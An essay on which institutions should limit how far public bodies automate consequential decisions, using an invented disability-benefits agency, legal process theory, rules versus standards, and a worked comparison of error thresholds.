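# Which institution should decide how far public bodies may automate judgment

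## Automated decisions in public bodies and who can limit them

Public bodies, meaning government departments, agencies, courts, councils and other organisations that exercise public power, have used computers to calculate payments and check forms for decades. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit, a visa, a tax bill or a prison term. These are consequential decisions, meaning that they significantly affect a person's rights, money, liberty or access to services. In several countries, nobody has clearly settled how far public bodies may automate them. England and Wales have no specific legal framework for automating them, according to the Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025). New Zealand has no overarching law, standards or guidance either, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making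 by government* (2026).

Suppose a legislature has created a disability benefit for people whose condition substantially limits their daily lives, and about 100,000 people claim it each year. An official at the benefits agency reads and weighs each claimant's form and medical evidence, then decides whether to pay. Claimants wait months for an answer. A supplier offers the agency an AI system that reads the same file and scores how well the claimant meets the test. The agency asks whether the system may refuse claims without an official.

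The agency is invented, but real agencies are in similar positions. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2026), for example, cover automation to support disability benefit decisions.

### Four degrees of automation

The degree of automation is how much of a decision the system makes. At the low end, the system informs an official. For example, Veterans Affairs Canada's Claim Summary Tool organises the medical and service records in a veteran's disability application and highlights key details. Staff review the information and make the final decision on every application. Even a summary has some effect on discretion, an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes after weighing the facts of a case. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) study all 409 systems in the Canadian government's public AI register and argue that tools of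 this sort move staff from interpreting material to verifying an interpretation they did not make.

At the next level of automation, the system recommends an outcome. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a tool of roughly this kind for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. According to the British magazine Big Issue, the tool compares the health condition a claimant enters with a central list and picks the closest match, which the department uses to register the claim. A human agent reviews the case and decides on the award. The tool reportedly gets 87% of matches right. An earlier version, used from 2020 to 2024, got only 35% right because it compared spellings and ignored context, according to GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*. The match is a recommendation about only one part of the decision.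 In the invented agency, a full recommendation would put the word "refuse" at the top of the file, and an official would be free to disagree.

A system may also decide subject to human review, meaning that it produces the outcome and an official can change it. Whether a scheme belongs in this category depends on what the official has the power and the time to do. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) is a hard case. Guardian Australia (2025) reported, from an internal staff briefing, that from mid-2026 a computer program would generate participants' support plans and staff would have no discretion to amend them. The NDIS's *a new way of planning* says that trained staff will always approve the plans. Both statements can be true, but an official who must approve a plan and may not alter it adds little more than a signature. A participant who wants a different result has to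 ask for an internal review and then go to an outside tribunal.

Human reviewers need time as much as they need power. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the US Agriculture Department. If a careful review takes an hour, the benefits agency needs about 60 full-time officials to review 100,000 claims in a year. With only five officials, each claim gets about five minutes, which is not long enough to read a medical file.

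Finally, the system may decide alone, and the outcome takes effect before any official has looked at the case. Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist* recounts that the UK benefits department had a policy of automatically suspending some Universal Credit payments and later rolled it back. A program that applies a fixed rule can also decide alone, without AI. A minister told Parliament in January 2026 that the department uses automated decisions in some areas but does not use AI to automate decisions about access to its services (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The benefits agency is asking to let AI make decisions alone, including refusals.

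### How widely public bodies use these systems

The best official count comes from the United States, where the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of those, about one in eight, as high-impact, and the Department of Veterans Affairs alone reported 215. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation, agencies had left out some of the required information about safeguards, such as testing before launch, monitoring and routes of appeal.

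The count depends on who defines the category. In 2024 it covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. It now covers only systems whose output is the "principal basis" for one. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had since downgraded, nine of them in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category too. A system that makes recommendations can therefore easily drop out of the figures if an official nominally makes the decision. The figures also leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which are exempt. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in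 March 2026.

The systems in Canada's register, which opened in November 2025, appear less intrusive. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the 409 systems serve internal purposes and about a fifth use personal information. In the UK, nobody in central government keeps a full tally, a minister conceded in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had recorded 55 algorithmic tools used in administrative decisions in its own register as of 2025.

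Fifty-five is a count of tools, and a single tool can affect a very large number of people. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, quotes a figure of 44.46 million claims handled by automated processes in UK welfare benefits. Handling a claim can mean no more than moving data between screens, so that figure overstates automated judgment about as much as the number of tools understates it. The most useful figure would be the number of people who received a consequential decision that no official seriously considered, but no official source gives it.

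Current models can read a long medical file, apply written criteria to it and draft a reasoned letter of refusal. Developers also build them into agents, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes as software that can make decisions and work independently towards a set objective. Brookings warns that a pilot project an agency starts today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale.

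### Five questions inside one

"How far may the agency automate?" sounds like one question. It contains at least five.

1. May the agency automate refusals at all? Its powers come from a statute, and the statute may assume that a person will use them. The Law Commission regards it as an open legal question whether a public body may use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function.
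2. To what degree? The answer can vary within a single scheme. The agency could let the system grant clear claims alone and send every proposed refusal to an official.
3. What error rates and thresholds are acceptable? The threshold is the score at which the system's output changes from pay to refuse. Wherever it sits, some eligible people will lose money and some ineligible people will receive it, and choosing the score is close to writing a rule.
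4. What safeguards do claimants get? Candidates include notice that a system made the decision, reasons in plain language, a second look by a person and an appeal to an independent tribunal.
5. Was one person's outcome right? This claimant has this illness, this evidence and this refusal letter.

If a benefits agency shows that its system is more accurate than its officials, that bears heavily on how much error is acceptable and may change how much automation seems sensible. It still leaves open whether the state may refuse a disabled person's claim by machine. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that accurate results are not enough for people, who also want to know that power follows rules they recognise, for reasons they can understand, and that they can challenge it. Most claimants may care little about where a rule comes from when their payment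 arrives on time, but those whose claims fail have more reason to ask.

Setting an acceptable error rate is partly a technical question and partly a moral one. The match rate for Employment and Support Allowance, for example, is 87%. While an agent reviews each case, the 13 wrong matches in every hundred mostly inconvenience staff. The same error rate in final refusals would wrongly leave thousands of people without income. Statisticians can measure the rate, but they have no special authority to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable in exchange for a shorter queue, because that is a judgement about who should bear the harm from mistakes.

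Different institutions may therefore suit different questions. A legislature can debate in public whether machines should refuse disability claims, but it cannot read 100,000 files. A tribunal can carefully hear one claimant's evidence but will learn almost nothing from it about the error rate across other claims. Legal process theorists, a mid-twentieth-century American school of legal thought, started from this kind of mismatch and asked which institution is best placed to answer a given kind of question.

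### Four institutions and their tools

The candidates are legislatures, courts, agencies and professional bodies. Each has a characteristic legal tool, and the tools differ in whom they bind.

Legislatures act by statute. The UK Parliament changed the data protection rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). A statute could settle the benefits agency's case in one line by requiring an official to make every refusal. Legislatures seldom write the finer detail themselves. They delegate, giving another body the power to make rules or decisions within limits. The Australian disability scheme leaves much of what matters to participants to such rules. An Act provides for an assessment of each participant's support needs, while separate rules set the method that turns those needs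 into a budget, according to *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026), a page from Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing.

Agencies act by regulation or directive. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency or minister makes under delegated power. A directive is an instruction from one part of the executive to others, and the public usually has no direct right to enforce it. A deploying agency, such as a benefits agency, uses an automated system in its own decisions. A central rule-maker is an executive office or regulator that sets rules on automation for many deploying agencies. Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat took on this role in 2019 with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment for automated decision systems. Central rule-makers can also set conditions on funding. In the UK,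 a government team that wants funds for a tool covered by the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard must first commit to publishing a record of the tool, although no statute imposes the standard.

Courts act through judgments, and only when someone brings a case. Their main tool against public bodies is judicial review, which examines whether a body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. If a claimant proves that the benefits agency had no legal power to let a system refuse claims, the court can quash the refusal. It will normally send the claim back to the agency, which may then refuse it again by a lawful process. On appeal, a tribunal can often reconsider the evidence and award the benefit itself. Most claims reach neither a court nor a tribunal. The Law Commission notes that internal reviews by public bodies determine many more social security, immigration and tax claims than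 courts and tribunals do.

Professional bodies, such as medical councils, bar associations and judicial councils, set standards for an occupation. A medical council could tell doctors not to sign an assessment written by an automated system unless they have examined the claimant, and a doctor who ignored this would risk losing the right to practise. The standard would bind doctors but not the agency, so it would no longer affect the scheme if the agency stopped using doctors.

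Statute outranks the other three tools. A court can set aside a regulation that exceeds the power the legislature delegated, and the legislature can usually respond to a judgment it dislikes by changing the law. The system cannot run without a threshold and a degree of automation, so where none of the four sets them, the agency's project team chooses them or the supplier's default settings apply. UK laws address parts of the problem, but in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the overall picture "patchy and confused", found that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI, and asked the government for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

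## What legal process theory says about choosing an institution

According to Chayes and Rakoff (1998), in *The Legal Process School*, lawyers think of the law as a collection of processes as well as a body of rules. Legislatures, courts and officials make and apply the rules through these processes, and legal process theorists start with the processes. Their founding text is *The Legal Process*, a set of teaching materials by the Harvard law professors Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who circulated a "tentative edition" in 1958 but never finished it. Teachers copied the manuscript for decades until the law professors William Eskridge and Philip Frickey edited it for publication in 1994. By then, five sitting justices of the US Supreme Court had used it as students, according to Sebok (1996), in *Reading The Legal Process*.

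The book sets students 55 problems, such as drafting a lease, advising a legislator or deciding a case, and for each they must work out which way of deciding suits it. Hart and Sacks count private citizens among the people who make law, alongside courts, legislatures and agencies. They arrange them in what they call the Great Pyramid of Legal Order, in which each level has its own technique for reaching decisions.

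### The argument in four steps

In outline, the argument runs:

1. People disagree about substance, and they still need decisions that they can live under together.
2. Institutions differ in the information they can gather, the procedures they follow and the people they answer to, so each suits some questions better than others.
3. Who should decide is therefore a separate question from what the right decision is, and people who disagree about the answer may still agree about who should give it.
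4. A decision that the suitable institution duly makes should bind everyone until someone duly changes it.

A course on legislation that Hart prepared in 1941 with his colleagues Abe Feller and Walter Gellhorn shows how institutions differ. It began with *Norway Plains*, an 1854 Massachusetts case about a railway's liability for goods damaged in storage after their journey. Students traced the rule on liability through private practice, court judgments, legislation and finally regulation. Gellhorn concluded, in a passage quoted in Eskridge and Frickey's *The Making of The Legal Process* (1994), that judges had no means of gathering the social and economic data needed for sensible policy, whereas a legislature could investigate, appoint a commission, delegate to an agency and choose from a wider range of sanctions. Hart saw a similar division of labour during the Second World War as a lawyer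 at the Office of Price Administration, a federal agency that both drew up general economic plans and dealt with many particular problems.

Lawyers call this fit institutional competence, meaning how well an institution's structure, information and procedures suit it to answer a given kind of question. The idea predates the book, and Eskridge and Frickey credit it to Felix Frankfurter, who taught Hart at Harvard and later joined the Supreme Court. In their introduction to the 1994 edition, they wrote that good government depends on working out which institutions should make which decisions, a well-known line that readers sometimes wrongly attribute to Hart and Sacks.

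The argument is appealing in the case of the invented benefits agency. One person thinks a machine should never refuse a disabled claimant, and another thinks it is worse to leave claimants without an answer for months. Neither is likely to persuade the other, but they might agree that an elected legislature should settle the matter rather than a software supplier.

### The objection from values

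The most serious criticism of legal process theory is that the choice of who decides depends on views about what they should decide. Institutions are competent at particular tasks, so people who agree on the facts about each institution may still rank them differently because they disagree about the task. If the aim is correct payments and a short queue, the benefits agency looks like the best judge of whether an automated system may refuse claims, because it holds the case files and test results. If the aim is that nobody loses an income until a person has weighed the case, the test results matter little and a legislature looks better placed.

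Critical legal scholars, a movement in American law schools that treated legal reasoning as a form of politics, strongly criticized the legal process view. Gary Peller, whom Sebok quotes, described it as a belief in a "natural, functional correlation" between kinds of dispute and kinds of institution. That belief let lawyers think they could avoid moral and political argument. *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought* (Kennedy, 2021), written in 1970, argues that the scheme is indeterminate and open to strategic use. For example, an official who wants automation can cite the agency's expertise and an opponent can cite the legislature's mandate, and each can present a preference about the outcome as a neutral point about institutions. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and federal judge, also argued that nobody can choose an institution without making some choice about values.

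One reply is that Hart and Sacks never tried to do without values. In *The Forgotten Foundations of Hart and Sacks*, Barzun argues that their first chapter takes deliberately controversial positions on morality, law and legal knowledge. On this reading, they built their model on one strand of pragmatism, a philosophical tradition that tests ideas by the consequences of acting on them. Hart's class notes support this reading. He taught that law exists to promote "ends accepted as valid in the society", and wanted students to weigh the cost of a measure against the value of its objective. He also said the goal was to make a larger pie, so that every slice would be bigger, rather than divide a pie of fixed size.

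If Barzun is right, the critics misread the book when they accuse Hart and Sacks of feigning neutrality, but the underlying problem remains. A reader who rejects pragmatism, or who thinks that greater total welfare does not make up for a wrongful refusal, has no reason to accept the resulting choice of institution. Although Hart and Sacks start from disagreement about substance, their method depends on agreement about the purposes of government.

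People on both sides of the automation dispute may not need to agree on much to narrow the choice of institution. Both could accept that those affected should get a hearing and that voters should be able to remove whoever sets the policy. Those commitments already rule out leaving the decision to a supplier whose settings nobody chose. They do not settle whether the legislature should write the rule itself or leave it to a regulator that answers to the legislature, and people's views about automation are likely to affect which of the two they prefer.

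### When a decision binds

Hart and Sacks called the last step of the argument the principle of institutional settlement. It holds that decisions reached through properly established procedures are "binding upon the whole society unless and until they are duly changed". Suppose the legislature lets the benefits agency refuse claims by machine, provided that an official reconsiders any refusal on request. A judge who thinks this unwise should still apply the Act, the agency should still provide the reconsideration, and opponents should campaign for repeal. The principle protects only decisions by a body with the right to make them, so it does not cover a threshold that came with the software and that nobody in authority approved.

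The case for the principle is thin. Sebok finds only a few pages of argument for it and traces that argument to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who defended government as the alternative to war. Hart and Sacks wrote that without regular and peaceful methods of decision, people resort to violence. The risk of violence is a good reason to have some settled procedure, but it does not show that every settled procedure deserves obedience.

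Southern legislatures had enacted school segregation by their regular procedures while their states kept most Black citizens from voting. In 1954 the Supreme Court under Earl Warren held segregated public schools unconstitutional. The Warren Court's direction fitted badly with the argument of *The Legal Process*, and Sebok thinks this was an important reason why Hart and Sacks never published it. A defender of the Court can still use their terms by saying that a legislature has not "duly" decided anything about people it shut out, but "duly" then includes a judgement about equality. A milder version of the problem would arise if the benefits agency adopted automated refusals after a consultation that seriously ill claimants had no realistic chance of answering.

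### Fuller's test for courts

Sebok reads *The Legal Process* as adopting an account of courts by Lon Fuller, another Harvard professor, whose paper circulated for years before it was formally published. Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, defines adjudication by how affected people take part. Voters vote, traders bargain, and litigants present proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who has a duty to consider them. The judge at a livestock fair must be impartial but is not adjudicating in this sense, because the owner of a losing animal has no right to argue. Since litigants can take part only through argument, Fuller thinks the judge must be able to defend the decision with reasons, or the whole proceeding becomes a farce.

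Lon Fuller's test for whether a task belongs in court is whether the people affected by the decision could still participate meaningfully by presenting proofs and arguments.

His best-known example of a task that fails the test is dividing the paintings that a Mrs Timken left to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares". She did not specify which museum should get which. If the Gallery gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. The lawyers cannot sensibly argue about one picture until they know where the others are going, so they have no clear issue to argue. A judge would be tempted to mediate, or to let one museum divide the collection into two lots and the other pick.

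Fuller calls this a polycentric problem, borrowing the idea from Michael Polanyi. Each part of the answer changes what the other parts should be, so two sides cannot argue it as a single issue. He compares it to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand spreads tension through the whole web and a pull twice as strong produces a different pattern of tension, especially if a strand snaps. If a court set the price of aluminium, for example, it would affect the makers of steel and plastics. Many people would be involved, and a rise of three cents a pound would affect a different set of them from a rise of four, so the court would not know who the parties were until it had chosen the price.

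One claimant's appeal against the benefits agency passes this test easily. The claimant produces a consultant's letter, the agency produces its assessment, and the tribunal reasons from both. The threshold is harder for a court to settle this way, because nearly all the people affected would be absent from the courtroom. Suppose that 40,000 of the 100,000 claims fall below the threshold and a court orders an official to spend an hour on each proposed refusal. That would take about 24 full-time officials, and if the agency could not hire them it would have to move them from other tasks, so other people would wait longer. An order for half an hour would need about 12 officials and lengthen the waits by less. The agency could also lower the threshold so that fewer claims needed review, but it would then spend more and pay some people who do not qualify.

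Fuller did not think the line was sharp. He imagined a court that finds a railway negligent because it built no underpass at one crossing. That crossing may be no different from the railway's others, and building underpasses everywhere might kill more people, through blasting accidents for example, than would die if the crossings had only warning signs. He thought nearly every case has some hidden element of this kind, and that judges can handle it if they read precedents flexibly and adjust them as new problems appear. Where such elements are most important, he thought only two methods were suitable, direction by a manager or a bargain among those involved.

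The legal scholar John Allison objected, in *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (1994), that polycentric disputes are more common than Fuller and his followers recognised, at least in public administration. If most disputes between a citizen and an agency affect the agency's budget and other cases, a strict reading of the polycentricity test would keep courts out of much of their present work, while a loose reading would exclude very little.

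Theil (2015), writing about environmental rights in *Polycentricity*, adds that courts have arguably proved able to cope with polycentric issues. A leading precedent binds countless people who had no say in it, and the common law has dealt with many polycentric issues in this way without necessarily running into the trouble Fuller described. This is fair evidence that courts can manage such cases, but weaker evidence that they decide them better than an agency or a legislature would. The test still seems useful as a warning about particular rulings, because a court takes on much less when it decides whether the agency had legal power to automate refusals than when it chooses the score.

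### Comparing imperfect institutions

A task that fails Fuller's test must go to another institution, which will have limits too. Neil Komesar, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, centred his work on this problem. His method, comparative institutional analysis, means choosing between institutions by comparing their actual performance with one another's rather than with an ideal. Cole's *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* explains that Komesar counts markets and communities as institutions, alongside political processes and courts. The approach grew out of the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who wrote that the choice is always between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures".

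People who examine only one institution tend to call for government when they find a fault in the market, then for the market when they find a fault in government. Komesar compared institutions instead in his dispute with the legal scholar Richard Epstein. Epstein wanted courts to protect many more owners against regulation that reduces the value of their property. Komesar replied that courts could resolve only a small fraction of the resulting claims, and that a judiciary large enough for all of them would have a different character. He concluded that most owners might be better off putting up with the legislature's faults. A proposal to give each of 40,000 refused claimants a full court hearing would face the same difficulty.

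Komesar compares institutions mainly by who can take part in them and at what cost. Shaffer, in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, describes two ways participation goes wrong. A small, well-organised group may get its way at everyone else's expense, which Komesar calls minoritarian bias. Or a majority may ignore the harm its choice does to a small group, which he calls majoritarian bias. Shaffer's example of the second is American security policy after the attacks of September 2001, when the majority had reasonable fears and minorities felt the measures most severely.

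None of the candidate institutions does well in the case of the benefits agency. Legislators answer to voters, most of whom do not claim the benefit and may notice its cost more than its wrongful refusals, and suppliers can afford lobbyists. A claimant who goes to court needs time, advice and stamina, which illness tends to reduce. Professional bodies give votes to their members but not to claimants. In the software market, the agency is the customer and claimants cannot switch to another agency, so a product can sell well while serving them badly.

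Shaffer reports that some critics find Komesar's method too narrow, because it concentrates on incentives and neglects institutions' habits and histories. Others find it unwieldy, because it has so many variables. The objection from values also applies to it. Komesar takes no position on which social goal an institution should pursue, but ranking institutions by participation already gives participation a good deal of weight. Cole prefers to compare institutions by their effects on total welfare, which could easily produce a different ranking.

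### Evidence about real institutions

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, complained in 2003 that their colleagues argued about how an ideal judge should read a statute but rarely asked how well real judges, with limited time and information, would apply that method, or how agencies and legislatures would respond. On this view, a claim that an institution is competent needs evidence about its actual capacities and the effects of relying on it.

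Such evidence is hard to get. In a 2006 book, Vermeule concluded that disputes about interpretation are in principle empirical but too hard to settle in practice. According to Shaffer, Vermeule therefore turned to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and advised judges to keep to the text and leave ambiguous passages to agencies or legislatures. Shaffer objects that judges would then make the same choice of institution in every context, even though agencies and legislatures also have defects.

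Automated decisions may be easier to study than methods of reading statutes. The benefits agency could run its system on old claims, ask experienced officials to decide the same claims without seeing the system's answers, and have a panel examine the cases where they differ. That would give error rates for both the system and the officials. It is much harder to find out whether a legislature would have chosen a better threshold than a regulator, because a country seldom runs the same scheme both ways.

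The burden of proof therefore affects who decides while the evidence is unclear. Officials go on deciding if the agency must prove that its system is safe before it refuses anyone, whereas the system decides if critics must prove that it is unsafe. Vermeule's advice that judges defer to agencies on unclear statutes has a similar effect, because it leaves the agency's choice in place.

### An application to AI

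Matthew Scherer, an American attorney, applied this way of thinking to AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He looked for earlier scholarship on AI regulation and institutional competence and found none. He introduces his comparison of legislatures, agencies and courts with the line about which institutions should make which decisions, which he credits to Hart and Sacks although their editors wrote it. He compares the three roughly on expertise, legitimacy and speed.

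Scherer wants legislatures to set the goals. Legislators are elected, so they have the best claim to decide questions of value, including how much risk the public should bear. They should also decide whether there are areas, such as policing and the military, where people should never hand responsibility to a machine. But legislators are generalists and short of time. After the 2012 elections, the Democrats' campaign committee recommended that new members of Congress spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and similar calls. Scherer would therefore have legislators delegate the details.

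Agencies would decide the details, since they can hire specialists, investigate on their own initiative and act before anyone suffers harm. But Scherer cautions that when a technology is new, the few people who understand it can earn more in industry, and that rule-making can take so long that the product is obsolete before the rule takes effect.

Courts would handle harm after it occurs. Scherer uses "courts" to mean the tort system, in which injured people sue for compensation. He thinks trials are excellent for finding out what happened in one case but poor for finding out what usually happens. Lawyers choose cases for the likely payout, and the evidence focuses on the feature that went wrong. A jury that hears about one disastrous investment by an automated financial adviser may never learn that the adviser made money for its client overall.

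Scherer turned this division into a proposed statute. The legislature would set out the statute's purposes, create an agency to certify AI systems as safe, and have to ratify the agency's definition of AI, because that definition sets the limits of the agency's power. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. The makers, sellers and operators of an uncertified system would be liable without proof of fault, and a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them.

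Scherer's conclusions carry over only in part to decisions by public bodies, because he was writing about the risk to the public from AI in general, and mostly about products that companies build and sell. He also leaves professional bodies out of his comparison. The courts he describes award compensation after an injury, whereas judicial review can sometimes halt a scheme before it has harmed anyone. The agency he describes is an outside specialist that certifies other people's products, whereas the benefits agency would be judging a system it wants to use itself, while under pressure to shorten its own queue.

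## Why automating a judgment means making a rule

If a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year and each takes an hour to decide, it needs about 60 officials, who each decide roughly 1,700. Each official has to work out what it means for a condition to "substantially limit" someone's daily life, and they will not all agree. A strict official's decisions affect only about 1,700 claimants. If a scoring system decides instead, one setting applies to all 100,000 claims, so whoever chooses that setting has more say over who gets paid than any official had.

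### Rules and standards

Lawyers would call the test of substantial limitation a standard. A rule for the same benefit might pay anyone who cannot walk 50 metres. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, says the difference is mainly one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content in advance, whereas a standard gets much of its content later, when someone applies it to a case. Kaplow was writing about conduct that a court judges afterwards, but the distinction fits benefit claims well enough if "in advance" means before the claim arrives.

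A rule usually takes more staff time to write than a standard, but less to apply. Suppose the agency needs 10,000 hours to write and test a rule that saves half an hour on every claim. With 100,000 claims a year, the rule saves 50,000 hours in its first year. With 1,000 claims a year, it would take 20 years to save the hours spent creating it. Agencies that run large schemes therefore have a strong reason to prefer rules, even without computers.

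People usually object that rules fit some cases badly. The 50-metre rule would refuse a person with severe epilepsy who walks easily, and it would pay someone whose poor walking barely affects the rest of their life. Drafters can add exceptions, and Kaplow points out that how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate matters. A system that weighs 400 facts about each claimant therefore still applies a rule, though a very detailed one, if the agency fixes the weights and the threshold before the claims come in.

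### From the front desk to the design team

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in Dutch student grants, where it took about thirty years. At first, officials decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to pay. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion.

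The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. A computer can print standard decisions only if someone has first sorted the possible decisions into categories, and once those categories exist, officials need to collect only the facts that determine which category a case belongs in. Automating the printing therefore forced the agency to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal.

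A 1986 Act then set out the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided alone, unless a student objected. When students began to send in their own data electronically, the clerks started to disappear as well. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy. Nobody in it handles ordinary cases, and the most important staff design the systems and link them together.

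Dutch traffic fines changed in the same way, but much faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the penalty. After 1990, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency sent out a fixed fine without human involvement. A driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing could previously hope for a smaller fine, but the new law did not allow this.

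Some discretion remained with the designers, who have to decide what a vague term means, which definitions to use and which databases to link. Bovens and Zouridis regard this as drafting rules, and argue that parliaments should be able to check and adjust the digital version of a law. In the student grant system, an administrative court later rejected the way designers had coded the provisions on travel expenses.

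In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis confined their argument to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework. They expected the change to come most easily where the law has an if/then form, because a law that lists interests for an official to weigh is hard to turn into a decision tree. The invented disability test is closer to a law that lists interests. Language models can now compare a case file with such a test, so open wording protects officials' discretion much less than it did.

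The figures have grown since. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decide about 90% of the country's 11 million yearly tax returns. They find that software developers and data analysts now hold much of the discretion. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building proposes changes, which managers approve or reject. Managers and ministers remain formally in charge, but managers can rule only on what the developers propose and may not notice that a technical change contains a policy choice.

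### Rule-making without the procedure

In the United States, an agency making a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to them. When it decides one person's case, it must give that person notice and a chance to reply. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron argued that automated systems make rules and decide cases at the same time, without the safeguards required for either. Programmers change a policy when they translate it into code, and the people it affects cannot see the change.

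Her main example is Colorado's benefits system, where programmers entered more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women, against federal law. A contractor built the software that applied the rules, but the state's own programmers wrote the tables that contained them, so outsourcing does not fully explain the errors.

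Some distortions come from simplifying the rules. At the time, US law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. Citron thought a programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Automation can also affect a policy before anyone writes it down. In Massachusetts, information technology specialists talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

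Whether such a change is legally a rule is less certain. Citron relies on a federal appeals court decision, which held that an agency had in fact adopted a rule because it followed its own policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. A system that applies the same code to hundreds of thousands of people seems a stronger example. But American law exempts rules that merely interpret existing ones from public comment, and Citron accepts that an agency could try to use this exemption. She adds that closed code makes it hard to tell which kind of rule the programmers have written.

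Her practical point holds whatever the courts decide, and it is stronger for thresholds than for the Colorado errors. Those errors conflicted with the law, so an auditor could compare the code with the statute and demand a correction. A statute that creates a disability benefit contains no scores, so an auditor cannot find the right threshold by checking the code against it. Whoever picks one fills a gap that the legislature left. Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies owe much of their power to public faith in their expertise. A threshold, however, can take effect without any expert having considered it.

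Claimants also lose the main advantage of a rule. Kaplow's case for rules depends partly on people being able to find out easily, in advance, how the law applies to them. A threshold in unpublished code is as rigid as a rule, but claimants cannot read it, so it gives them even less guidance than a standard would.

### Two thresholds for one system

Suppose that 60,000 of the 100,000 claims are valid and 40,000 are not. The agency tests its system on old files at two thresholds.

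| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 3% of 60,000 = 1,800 | 6% of 60,000 = 3,600 |
| Invalid claims paid | 10% of 40,000 = 4,000 | 4% of 40,000 = 1,600 |
| Total errors | 5,800 | 5,200 |

Threshold B gets 94.8% of decisions right, against 94.2% for threshold A, but it refuses twice as many entitled people. Moving from A to B prevents 2,400 wrongful payments and causes 1,800 more wrongful refusals.

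B makes fewer errors in total, but that total counts every error equally. Suppose a wrongful refusal is *w* times as bad as a wrongful payment. The harm from A is then 1,800*w* + 4,000 and the harm from B is 3,600*w* + 1,600, which are equal when *w* is 4/3. Anyone who thinks refusing an entitled disabled person is more than a third worse than paying someone who does not qualify should choose A, even though it is less accurate.

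No test on old files can measure *w*, and the sums of money involved don't determine it either. If every award is the same size, each mistake costs either the treasury or a claimant the same amount, but counting the mistakes equally assumes that a pound matters as much to the treasury as to a disabled person with no other income. A finance minister who worries that wrongful payments will destroy public support for the benefit might defend equal counting or even a lower *w*, but that argument would be political.

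Part of the choice is technical. Engineers can work out which combinations of error rates the system allows. They might also build a system that wrongly refuses 2% and wrongly pays 3%. This would improve on A and B on both counts, so people could prefer it without agreeing on *w*. Better systems therefore reduce the disagreement but do not end it, because the new system will also have a range of possible thresholds.

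The figure of 60,000 valid claims also depends on somebody's judgement. Under a loose standard, a claim is "valid" because a panel of experienced officials read the file and thought so. A stricter panel might have found only 50,000, which would have given the same system different error rates, so the choice of panel is part of the rule.

### Systems without an obvious threshold

The threshold is an easy example because someone has to enter the number. Suppose instead that the agency gives a language model the statute's text and the claimant's file, and the model answers "pay" or "refuse" without producing a score. This looks like an official applying a standard, since the standard's content seems to be decided case by case.

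But the same model reads every file under the same instructions, so its tendencies affect every claimant. The agency could measure them by testing the model on old claims. If the model refuses 6% of valid claims and pays 4% of invalid ones, its error rates match threshold B, though nobody chose B. Adding an instruction to refuse when the evidence is unclear could change thousands of outcomes. The staff who write the instructions make part of the rule. The supplier, which may never have heard of the benefit, makes another part, because its training shaped how the model interprets "substantially". A new version of the model could change the rule even if the agency's instructions stayed the same.

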